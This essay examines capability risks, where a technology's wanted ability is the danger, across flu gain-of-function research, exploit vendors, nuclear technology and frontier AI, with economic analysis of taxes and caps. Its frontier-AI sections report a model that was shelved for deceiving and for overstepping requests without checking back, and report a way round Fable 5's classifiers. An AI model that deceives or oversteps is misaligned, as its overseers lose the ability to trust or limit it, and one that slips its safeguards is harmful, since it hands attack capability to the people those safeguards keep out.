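# Governing technologies whose intended capability is the source of danger

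## What it means for a capability to be the danger

Some technologies do harm through their by-products, and others through what they enable people to do. A coal-fired power station produces smoke, but its owner earns money only from the electricity and would gladly sell it without the smoke if that cost no more. When a laboratory tests whether a flu virus can spread between mammals, the virus passing from one animal to the next is both the finding the researchers were looking for and the event that alarms people outside the laboratory, so the danger can't be removed without giving up the experiment.

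Economists call the smoke an externality, a cost that the price does not reflect and that falls on people other than those who cause it. Much environmental law deals with such costs by capping emissions, taxing them or making the polluter pay for the damage. This can work because the plant can fit a scrubber and still make electricity. The smoke is a side-effect risk, which comes from something the maker does not want and can in principle reduce while keeping the goal. A capability risk comes from the property the maker is trying to create or improve.

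Soot from a power station and a pandemic started by a laboratory flu experiment are both externalities, because both harm strangers, though the pandemic's scale would be enormous. The two risks differ in separability, the degree to which someone can remove the harmful property without losing the useful one. Engineers can remove most of the soot from electricity generation, but nobody can remove spread between mammals from an experiment designed to study it.

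The same difficulty arises in research that alters pathogens, in tools for breaking into computers and in the most advanced AI. But these fields are organised very differently, with different funders and different authorities, if any, that can stop the work.

### Pathogen research

H5N1 avian influenza, or bird flu, rarely infects people. Anthony Fauci explained why it still worried health officials in his 2012 testimony to the US Senate, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. There had been about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, and nearly 60 per cent of them were fatal. Almost all of those patients had caught the virus directly from birds. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it apparently could not spread efficiently from person to person.

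In 2011 two teams of scientists announced that they had made versions of H5N1 that could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability and which genetic changes it would need. Both teams worked with ferrets, the standard though imperfect stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for the work. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the teams' manuscripts concluded that H5N1 had greater potential to become transmissible among mammals, perhaps including humans, than scientists had believed.

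In *A flu virus risk worth taking*, Fauci, Nabel and Collins made the funders' case for the research. Health officials who know which mutations matter can look for them in circulating viruses, and spotting a threatening strain even a few months sooner gives them more time to prepare vaccines and stockpile drugs. Fauci testified that researchers also need to find out whether a more transmissible virus would still respond to existing drugs and vaccines. Kawaoka (2012), in *Flu transmission work is urgent*, went further and thought it "would be irresponsible not to study" the mutations, because they might emerge in nature. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of his argument, *Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research*, noted that some had already appeared in viruses circulating in certain countries.

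The same summary reports that Kawaoka's altered virus killed none of the infected ferrets, and that current vaccines and antiviral compounds worked against it. This is reassuring about one virus, but he could show it only after building and testing that virus. The funders conceded that a pandemic strain might arise in ways that no laboratory study predicts, and that the altered virus might behave differently in people than in ferrets. Their concession makes it less certain that the virus is dangerous and that the early warning is useful.

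Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, but research that makes pathogens more dangerous is disputed. CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes the purposes of that research as predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and developing other countermeasures.

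"Dual use" is a wider term for anything that people can use for both beneficial and harmful ends. In biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, described dual use research as having a "legitimate scientific purpose" but being open to misuse that threatens public health or national security (NSABB, 2012). Fauci acknowledged that much infectious-disease research fits that description. In 2012, US policy therefore created a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. NIH expected to keep funding some of this work, and Fauci told the senators that officials should weigh it case by case.

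The 2011 announcement led to a dispute over whether journals should print the papers in full and to a voluntary halt in the research, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Both depended heavily on cooperation because few people had the power to give orders, and the advisory board could only make recommendations. University scientists did the work, with one team outside the United States. Committees at their institutions reviewed its safety, and inspectors visited both laboratories several times.

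Grant funding is the strongest means of control in this field. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of certain pathogens and toxins, is a partial exception. Other federal oversight mostly did not cover privately funded research.

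The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal agencies from funding what it calls dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A federally funded scientist whose project may have strayed into this category must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and their eligibility for new ones for up to five years. This comes close to a prohibition for a university department that depends on federal money, but not for a company spending its own. According to a footnote on the policy's first page, stopping all such work by all US entities would require new legislation.

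### Offensive cyber tools

An offensive cyber tool starts from a mistake in software. The mistake is a vulnerability if an outsider can take advantage of it, for instance by sending the program input that it should reject but doesn't. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to break in. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, an update that fixes the flaw on every device whose owner installs it. An exploit is therefore most valuable before the maker learns of the flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available.

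Charrier and colleagues, who track zero-day attacks for Google, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. They could count only those that someone had detected and disclosed. Google identified a likely type of attacker for 42 of the 90. Decipher's *Commercial Surveillance Vendors Dominated Zero-Day Exploitation in 2025* (2026) lists 18 for commercial surveillance vendors and 15 for state espionage groups, the two largest shares. Financially motivated groups accounted for the other nine.

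CyberInsider describes commercial surveillance vendors as companies that develop spyware and exploit tools for government clients. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to states' own hacking groups. That ranking rests on fewer than half the cases and could easily be wrong, but the commercial supply is certainly large. Governments that could never have found such flaws themselves can now buy tools that exploit them. Decipher lists journalists and political dissidents among the people whose devices spyware customers target.

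The usefulness of hacking tools is almost inseparable from their danger. Clients buy spyware to break into devices, so a vendor whose exploits stopped working would have nothing to sell. Defenders also rely on working attacks. They hire testers to attack their systems and show them where an intruder could get through, which testers can't do with methods that don't work.

Hacking has no single funder, and no one has a general power to stop it. States pay for their own hacking groups, and some also pay vendors. Criminal groups get their money from their victims. Governments can regulate the vendors on their territory, but they are also the vendors' customers.

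Software makers can fix flaws one at a time without anybody's permission. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of zero-days in 2025, down steeply from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues read this as a sign that stronger browser defences are working, though they add that attackers may have become better at hiding. But the share for operating systems rose to 44 per cent, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, so the makers have moved attackers to other kinds of target without stopping them.

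### Frontier AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules its developers write for each task. The developers run the program on vast amounts of text and other data while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Further training rewards the program for completing tasks such as fixing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

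Developers want more capable AI models, ones that solve harder problems in more subjects and work for longer without help. Customers pay for that capability, and investors fund it because they expect customers to pay more. Few of them want a tool for breaking into computer systems. But a model that can read code well enough to repair it can also read code well enough to find security flaws, so it gains skill at breaking in as it gains skill at programming. This is a by-product capability, a dangerous ability that comes with a more general one people wanted, whether or not anyone intended it. The developer cannot remove it without making the model a worse programmer.

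Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company gave access only to selected defenders. In about two months, roughly 50 partner organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By June, the slow part of security work was checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within six to twelve months, and wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to release such abilities generally.

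The leading models have kept improving since. They now work as agents that plan and carry out long jobs with little supervision, and they can do far more than find ordinary bugs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the bills it describes would let a federal body limit how fast a company's models gain capability, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

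Private companies carry out the work, and until the summer of 2026 they also decided who could use the results. On 12 June that year, the US government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not spell out the concern, but that officials had apparently learned of a way around the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had good reason to play the matter down, but if its account is right, the request that worried officials was one that defenders make every day.

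The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and it also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. By mid-July, two unnamed sources had told CNBC that the administration now chose which companies got the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

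An order asks developers to show the government powerful models before releasing them to the public (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as licensing in all but name. Hashim and colleagues likewise treat approval before release as the administration's current practice, and they count three serious proposals in Congress that would explicitly let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to the June order but said it favours such a power under a fair and transparent statutory process.

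The US government can stop a frontier model, at least for a few weeks, and has done so. The legal basis for doing this routinely remains unsettled. The government's control is strongest over release to customers, which comes after the developer has built the capability.

In all these fields, someone pays for the dangerous property or for an ability that comes with it. A health agency pays to learn how a virus could spread, a government client pays for a way into a phone, and a software firm pays for a model that understands its code. Regulators therefore face willing buyers, sometimes including the state. Pollution rules, by contrast, developed around factory owners who would gladly eliminate their smoke if doing so were cheap enough. It is unclear which rules designed for unwanted by-products still work when the danger comes from what the customer wants to buy.

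## The difference between harmful side effects and dangerous capabilities

A rule that works on smoke may fail on a virus or a hacking tool, because the harm may come from the very capability the maker wants. If an engineer could remove the harm completely, the owner of a sooty power station would still have what they wanted, but a spyware vendor would not, since spying is the purpose of the product.

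A risk is separable if people can remove the danger without damaging the ability they want from the technology. Side-effect risks are separable, but capability risks are not. This includes dangerous capabilities that are unintended by-products, because removing them damages the more general ability that people wanted.

A factory's soot is still a side effect if the owner refuses to pay for a filter, because the definition depends on whether the harm can be separated from the benefit, not on whether anyone has done so. Separability is a matter of degree. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the soot and only slightly reduces profit, the soot is highly separable. A safety catch that stopped half of all attacks and half of all legitimate work would barely separate the harm from the benefit.

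The answer also depends on how one describes the goal, so whoever applies the test has to name the goal first. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether H5N1 could come to spread between mammals, and every version of that experiment involves the virus spreading. The health agency that helped pay for it wanted earlier warning of pandemics, and it could get some warning in other ways, such as by sampling more birds. Both descriptions are accurate. Scientists defending the experiment will naturally give the narrow description and critics the broad one, so they disagree partly about which goal counts.

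Thomas Douglas, in his chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), makes a similar idea central to what he calls the dual-use problem. The problem arises when someone must choose among options that affect whether a piece of knowledge or technology is created or spreads. The knowledge or technology has good and bad uses, and any option that makes the good use more likely also makes the bad use more likely. It must also be unclear which option is right. A sooty power station doesn't meet this definition, because fitting a filter reduces the harm and keeps the electricity.

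### Why weakening a tool can backfire

A hypothetical plant produces benefits of 100 and does 40 of harm to the people around it, so society's net gain is 60. A filter that costs 10 and removes 90 per cent of the harm would reduce the harm to 4 and raise the net gain to 86.

Suppose a software tool has 1,000 honest users, who each gain one unit of benefit from it, and two attackers, who each use it to do 300 units of harm. A regulator used to regulating smoke might target the dangerous property itself and make the developer halve the tool's power. Assume that this halves both the benefit and the harm. The regulator could instead screen the tool's users, which shuts out one attacker but also 100 honest people who can't prove who they are. Or the regulator could leave both the tool and its users alone and help potential victims protect themselves, so that each attack does half as much harm.

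| | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool as it is | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Half the power | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| One attacker and 100 honest users shut out | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Half the harm per attack | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Each of these measures halves the harm. Only weakening the tool leaves society worse off than before, because honest users lose as large a share of the tool's usefulness as attackers do. The figures for the other measures are admittedly generous. Screening would stop being worthwhile if it shut out more than 300 honest users for each attacker it kept out. Protecting victims costs money, but society could spend up to 300 on it and be no worse off than if it had done nothing.

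When benefit and harm are both proportional to a tool's power, as they are here, the regulator should either ban the tool or leave its power unrestricted. The net gain is 400 times the fraction of power that remains, so full power is best. With four attackers instead of two, each unit of power would do more harm than good, so a ban would be best.

A cap makes sense when harm rises faster than benefit. If harm rises with the cube of power, a tool half as powerful does an eighth of the harm. Half power then gives a net gain of 500 − 75 = 425, slightly better than the 400 at full power. A cap at about three-quarters of full power does better still, with a net gain close to 500. If a cap removes just 1 per cent of the power, the honest users lose 10. If harm rises with power raised to the exponent *k*, it falls by about *k* per cent of 600, which is 6*k*. A small cut therefore increases the net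 gain whenever *k* is greater than 10/6, or about 1.7.

The real curve probably differs between fields. For epidemics it has a steep stretch, because an infection dies out if each patient passes it to fewer than one other person on average, but can keep growing if that number is slightly more than one. The curve for hacking tools is harder to guess, since a modest exploit against a widely used program may do more damage than a brilliant exploit against one that few people use.

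Sometimes no filter, screen or cap is available, and the only choice is whether to go ahead. Douglas imagines such a case, in which a scientist could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. There is a 50 per cent chance that the knowledge leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not pursue the project. But if the chance of an attack were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives and the project should go ahead. Douglas accepts that real decision-makers may have no good evidence about such probabilities, and it is hard to imagine an expert panel that could reliably tell 2 per cent from 5.

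### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction between side-effect risks and capability risks resembles the one between harm that people merely foresee and harm that they intend, but the two may not match exactly. Philosophers discuss the second distinction under the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good.

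The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the difference between intended harm and harmful side effects with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the second attack can be permissible.

The traditional doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must not intend the bad effect, and must avoid it if the good effect can be achieved without it. The bad effect must not be the means of achieving the good one. The good effect must be important enough to make up for the bad one. Lack of intent therefore never excuses a harm by itself. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that the aim was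 only to relieve the pain.

Like the factory owner whose smoke harms people, Fouchier and Kawaoka did not intend anybody to fall ill. But they set out to obtain the dangerous property itself, so judged by separability they belong with the spyware vendor. In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) explain that a researcher can have a dangerous "design-purpose", such as showing how a vaccine could be made ineffective, in the service of a benevolent purpose, such as improving the vaccine. Nuclear physicists could reason this way about the atomic bomb. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes some who saw that their knowledge might deter war and still doubted whether they should seek it.

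People can also intend a harm that is a side effect of the technology. For example, a factory owner might let soot drift over a neighbour's orchard to force a sale, but a filter would remove the soot and leave the factory running.

The doctrine accounts for separability through the duty to avoid the bad effect where the good can be achieved without it. This duty requires the factory owner to buy the filter, but it requires very little of someone whose goal is the dangerous property. In that case, the justification depends almost entirely on whether the good is important enough.

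Some writers, such as Briggle (2005) in *Double Effect and Dual Use*, nonetheless treat dual use as a modern parallel to double effect. Suzanne Uniacke disagrees in another chapter of the collection to which Douglas contributed. She argues that in standard examples of double effect, the harm is certain or highly probable and the person causes it directly. In dual-use cases, the harm is only possible, often with a probability nobody can estimate, and it happens only if somebody else misuses the work.

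She still holds the researcher responsible because, in her view, people are answerable for what others do if they could reasonably foresee it and gave them the means or the opportunity. She compares the researcher to a bartender who knows that, sooner or later, a customer will drive home drunk and perhaps kill someone. The bartender doesn't want this, but has to take it into account and has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent it. John Forge, in the same collection, takes a stricter view. He suggests that a scientist whose work has a known bad use should justify the project as if the bad use were its main purpose, and then offer the good use as a reason for not abandoning it.

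These are sensible standards for a person's conscience, but a regulator has a practical reason to look at separability instead of intention. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The public will therefore tend to think that scientists whose work it dislikes intended the dangers. Engineers and scientists don't need to know anyone's intentions to investigate whether a harmful property can be removed from a machine or an experiment. They still need some judgement to say what the goal was, but double effect has a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. They have no agreed way to tell a harm that is part of someone's means from one that is merely very close to it.

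### Reactor fuel and peaceful explosions

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many early ones ran on weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Designers chose it because it makes a small core a strong source of neutrons. A thief or a government could also use it in a bomb. In 1978 the United States began a programme to run such reactors on low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and is too dilute for a practical weapon.

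Lowering the fuel's enrichment from 93 per cent to just under 20 would have meant fewer neutrons if engineers had changed nothing else. They needed nearly five times as much uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, so they developed denser fuels that fit more uranium into the same space. Operators have since converted dozens of reactors, usually with a small loss of performance, although some of the most powerful reactors still need fuels denser than those now in use.

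The original designers chose the dangerous reactor fuel deliberately, so a test based only on their choice would group it with spyware. But they chose it for the neutrons, which turned out to be available another way. The danger, like the soot, could therefore be removed with only a modest sacrifice.

With so-called peaceful nuclear explosions, the useful capability was also the dangerous one. From the late 1950s the United States, and later the Soviet Union, looked for civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Planners hoped to dig harbours and canals with them, and engineers tried using them to free natural gas from rock. Fallout was an unwanted side effect, and engineers could reduce some of the harm by working on devices that produced less of it. But digging a canal required the same enormous release of energy from a small package that makes nuclear explosives useful as weapons. A device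 without that force could not have moved the earth, and a country that tested one for peaceful purposes could learn a good deal about weapons. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", including explosions for peaceful purposes. China argued during the negotiations for letting peaceful explosions continue, but settled for a clause that allows a later conference to reconsider them. The technology for peaceful explosions could not be separated from the technology for bombs. The other governments gave up little by banning peaceful explosions, because conventional explosives and ordinary drilling could do most of the same jobs, such as digging canals, without contaminating the ground or natural gas.

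### Accidents in the laboratory

A laboratory leak is a side-effect risk even when the laboratory is pursuing a dangerous capability, because the researchers don't intend the virus to escape. Sealed cabinets, filtered air and careful training make a leak less likely without interfering with the experiment, but they don't rule it out. In 2004, SARS escaped from a virology institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill, and one of them, the mother of an infected student, died.

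The expected harm of a leak is the chance that it happens multiplied by the damage that the escaped virus would do. Biosafety measures mostly reduce the chance, but an experiment that makes a virus spread better increases the damage, so the more successful the research is, the worse an accident would be. Containment also can't stop people from misusing the results after publication. The inspectors who visited the two H5N1 laboratories could judge whether the virus was likely to escape, but their findings couldn't settle whether journals should print the papers.

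An accidental research result can itself be dangerous. Miller and Selgelid recount how Australian scientists, trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, altered a mild mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice and mice with natural resistance. They published the finding in 2001. This case is hard to classify. The virus's deadliness was a side effect, since a contraceptive doesn't have to be lethal and the scientists would have preferred one that wasn't. But destroying the virus would not erase the knowledge of how to make it. *Dual-use decision making* points out that poxviruses are genetically similar, and someone might use the research to modify one that spreads among people.

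Project Jefferson, a classified American biodefence programme, became public in the same year. Miller and Selgelid describe its purpose as reproducing a published Russian result, a strain of anthrax bacteria that resisted a vaccine. This was a capability risk from the start, because vaccine resistance was the intended result.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 largely because of its skill at hacking, which is a good example of a by-product capability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. The skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) likewise treats defensive and offensive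 uses as applications of the same capabilities.

An AI model's skill at defending software briefly seemed separable from its skill at attacking it. In March, Anthropic judged its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues then compared it with Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, its maker, had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Using Mythos Preview this way didn't require expertise either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. By April, people could no longer rely on the gap between defensive and offensive skill for protection.

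This is the developer's own account, and only Anthropic knows everything that went into the training. "Not explicitly" could also leave room for security problems among the ordinary coding tasks. The outside evidence is consistent with the account, though. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, does as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The sceptics offer this as a reason to calm down, but GPT-5.5's similar results are also what one would expect if strong hacking skill tends to come with strong general skill, whichever company builds the model.

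With a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic left the skill in place and tried to keep users from reaching it by adding classifiers, programs that trigger when they detect dangerous material. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as the company's Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. The classifiers therefore do separate the dangerous skill from the model's other abilities, but only by restricting access to it. The skill is still in the model, and anyone who gets past the classifiers can use it.

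Classifiers that block dangerous requests also hinder defenders, who often need to ask for the same things as attackers. According to Anthropic, the request behind the US order of June 2026 was of this kind. Classifiers block some attackers and some honest users, but leave the tool's underlying capability unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had a different kind of fault. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked of it without checking back. These reasons concern the model's behavior, not the extent of its capabilities. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model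 after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them, so OpenAI will have a better product if it can train the deception out. The deception is therefore a side-effect risk, and removing it serves both the company's commercial interest and the public's safety. Overstepping is less clear-cut. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. An agent can't do that if it stops to ask about every step, but it is dangerous if it never asks, so the developer has to limit the same skill it is trying to sell.

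Curing the misbehaviour would also leave any capability risk where it was. A perfectly obedient model helps whoever gives it orders, including an attacker.

### Objections to the distinction

Separability helps to show which measures are likely to work, but how much concern a technology deserves depends on the size of its harms and benefits. A critic might object that the label "capability risk" is useless because all technology is dual use. By the test of separability, a kitchen knife does belong with spyware, since nobody can make a knife that cuts only vegetables. But if each attacker in the software example did 3 of harm instead of 300, the net gain would be 994 out of a possible 1,000, and no regulator would intervene. Knives also do little harm per misuse, hurting a few people at most, and the police can deal with it afterwards. A single misuse of a pandemic virus could outweigh the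 benefits of a whole field of research.

In *Conceptualizing dual use*, Hähnel asks whether dual use is a property of technologies or a precondition for certain trade-offs. The trade-off is the more useful idea for governance. Douglas's requirement that the right choice be unclear already excludes the knife. Thinking in terms of trade-offs also explains how an unchanged exploit can lose most of its danger once the owners of vulnerable devices install the patch.

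Emissions look separable from energy production now because substitutes for fossil fuels exist, but for a long time they didn't. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, says that solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as when it was published, and describes the wind turbines and batteries of 1975 as relatively primitive. Someone who applied the test then might well have concluded that a modern economy couldn't produce its energy without emissions.

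Condon writes in *Is Climate Change an Externality?* that the cost of reducing air pollution from cars seemed high enough to bankrupt the industry until the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases, made it manageable. Condon argues that carmakers invented the converter only because the law threatened to shut them down. That goes slightly too far, since the engineer Eugene Houdry had patented one in the 1950s, but carmakers didn't fit them widely until the law left them little choice.

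Separability can change, and governments can help to change it. A finding that a risk is inseparable reflects present techniques, so officials should check it again in a few years. The pollution cases were promising from the start because drivers bought petrol to travel, and removing the fumes took nothing away from them. A spyware client wants an exploit because it breaks into the phone, so no inventor can remove that danger and still supply a working exploit. Inventors can still serve the broader goal by another route, as engineers did with the reactors. Flu researchers might likewise study a safer virus. Whether they could learn enough from it is uncertain, but the prospects may improve with their methods.

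The Second Thoughts essay predicts that safe AI will probably never beat unsafe AI on economic grounds, unlike clean energy, where the safer product often became the cheaper one. This looks too pessimistic about misbehaviour, since a deceptive assistant is a worse product and OpenAI chose not to sell one. But it looks about right for hacking skill because, on present evidence, removing that skill would also make a model worse at understanding its customers' code, and so harder to sell.

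## Why taxes and liability lose force when the product is the hazard

Carmakers cleaned up their exhaust because the law limited it. A government can also tax pollution and let each firm find the cheapest way to avoid the tax. Economists call such charges Pigouvian taxes, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who argued for them in 1920. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, state that the tax on an activity should equal its marginal social damage, the harm that one more unit of it does.

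Suppose a power station emits 100 tonnes of soot and each tonne does $50 of harm. The owner can filter out the first tonne for $1, the next for $2, and so on up to $100 for the last. The owner filters nothing without a tax, but with a tax of $50 a tonne, the owner saves money by filtering 50 tonnes, at a total cost of $1,275, and paying the tax on the rest. The neighbours suffer $2,500 less harm, the station produces as much electricity as before, and the government doesn't need to know what filtering costs.

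### What a tax on danger would need

Officials can set a tax on soot because they can measure it and know roughly how much harm a tonne causes. The tax works well because polluters can cut soot without cutting output. Each of these conditions is doubtful when the product itself is the hazard.

There is no obvious unit to tax. Officials could count the exploits a vendor sells, but one might open a billion phones and another only a discontinued printer. They would also struggle to estimate the harm per unit, because it depends on the buyer, whereas a tonne of soot does the same damage whatever the electricity was for. A tax on each sale would charge the same amount to a tester who uses an exploit to help a hospital and a secret police force that uses the same exploit to hurt a dissident.

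The developer also can't install a filter to remove the harm, as a polluting factory can. It can lower its tax or liability bill only by selling less or by selling a weaker product, and weakening the product can leave society worse off if honest users lose as much as attackers. A perfectly set tax would still do some good, because a developer who had to pay for all the expected harm would drop any product that did more harm than good. But someone would have to know the expected harm to set that tax, and the government could then simply decide whether to allow the product.

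Baumol and Oates observed that the textbook tax had rarely proved feasible even for ordinary pollution. They suggested that officials instead choose an acceptable standard of air or water quality and adjust the tax until polluters meet it. This works for a dirty river because officials can test the water every week. But they can't adjust a tax this way for a rare catastrophe such as a laboratory pandemic, because most years pass without one whether the tax is far too low or about right.

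Sometimes the government would be taxing itself. If a health agency paid a levy on its own flu grants, or a police force paid one on spyware from a domestic vendor, the money would only go back to the treasury.

Taxes on AI are still being proposed. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others, but their most detailed designs deal with data centres and with the payroll taxes that governments lose when machines replace workers. Although utilities already meter electricity and water, Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to separate the electricity a company uses for AI from the rest.

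A tax can also raise money without correcting behavior. Faivre and Cen suggest using one to pay for AI oversight, and Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, floats a "token tax", a charge on the units of text that AI models process, to build a public savings fund. Such a tax could pay for patching software or watching for outbreaks. But it would do little to make a developer choose a safer model over a more dangerous one, because the tax per token would be the same for both.

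### When a limit works better than a price

A government can cap pollution instead of taxing it. With a tax, officials know what each tonne will cost the polluter but not how many tonnes the polluter will cut, while with a cap they know the number of tonnes but not the cost. With full information, they could reach the same result either way. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which is better when they lack that information.

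His answer depends on two slopes. Let *C″* be the amount by which the cost of cutting one more tonne rises with each tonne cut, and *B″* the change in the benefit of cutting one more tonne, which is negative because the worst harm goes first. Let σ be the typical size of the officials' error about the cost. For small errors, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

σ² (*C″* + *B″*) / 2*C″*².

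A tax suits harm that builds up evenly, while a cap works better when harm gets worse quickly. For example, if officials are typically wrong by $10 and the cost rises by $2 with each tonne, the tax does better by $12.50 when the benefit falls by $1 a tonne, but the cap does better by $50 when the benefit falls by $6 a tonne.

Greenhouse gases are well suited to a tax. Newell and Pizer estimated in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on them would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Warming depends on the gas that has built up over many decades, so a year of somewhat high emissions changes it very little.

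Weitzman's examples of the opposite case include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and the level of military offence that just overcomes a given defence. A small mistake near such a point does a great deal of harm, and he thought planners would often prefer quantities as "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". Epidemics have a tipping point of this kind, and hacking tools may have one too, if a little extra skill turns an attack that every bank can repel into one that no bank can.

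This is a strong argument for capping dangerous capabilities only if officials know roughly where the jump is. Suppose a model causes a $1 trillion disaster once its capability passes some threshold on a scale from 0 to 100, and officials think every point is equally likely to be that threshold. Each extra point of capability then adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster, or $10 billion in expected harm. The actual harm comes all at once, but expected harm rises in a straight line, which favours the tax under Weitzman's rule. The cap regains its advantage only as evidence narrows down where the jump is. Few firms could pay $10 billion a point, so in practice the tax would act as a ban on most of them.

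The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, has suggested capping the danger directly. In its example, no frontier company could run more than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in any month, as judged by outside assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a ceiling together with a deadline set by a foreign rival. Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months with all the company's computing power. The company has at most 30 months before it falls too far behind schedule. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the company would have to break the ceiling or miss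 the deadline.

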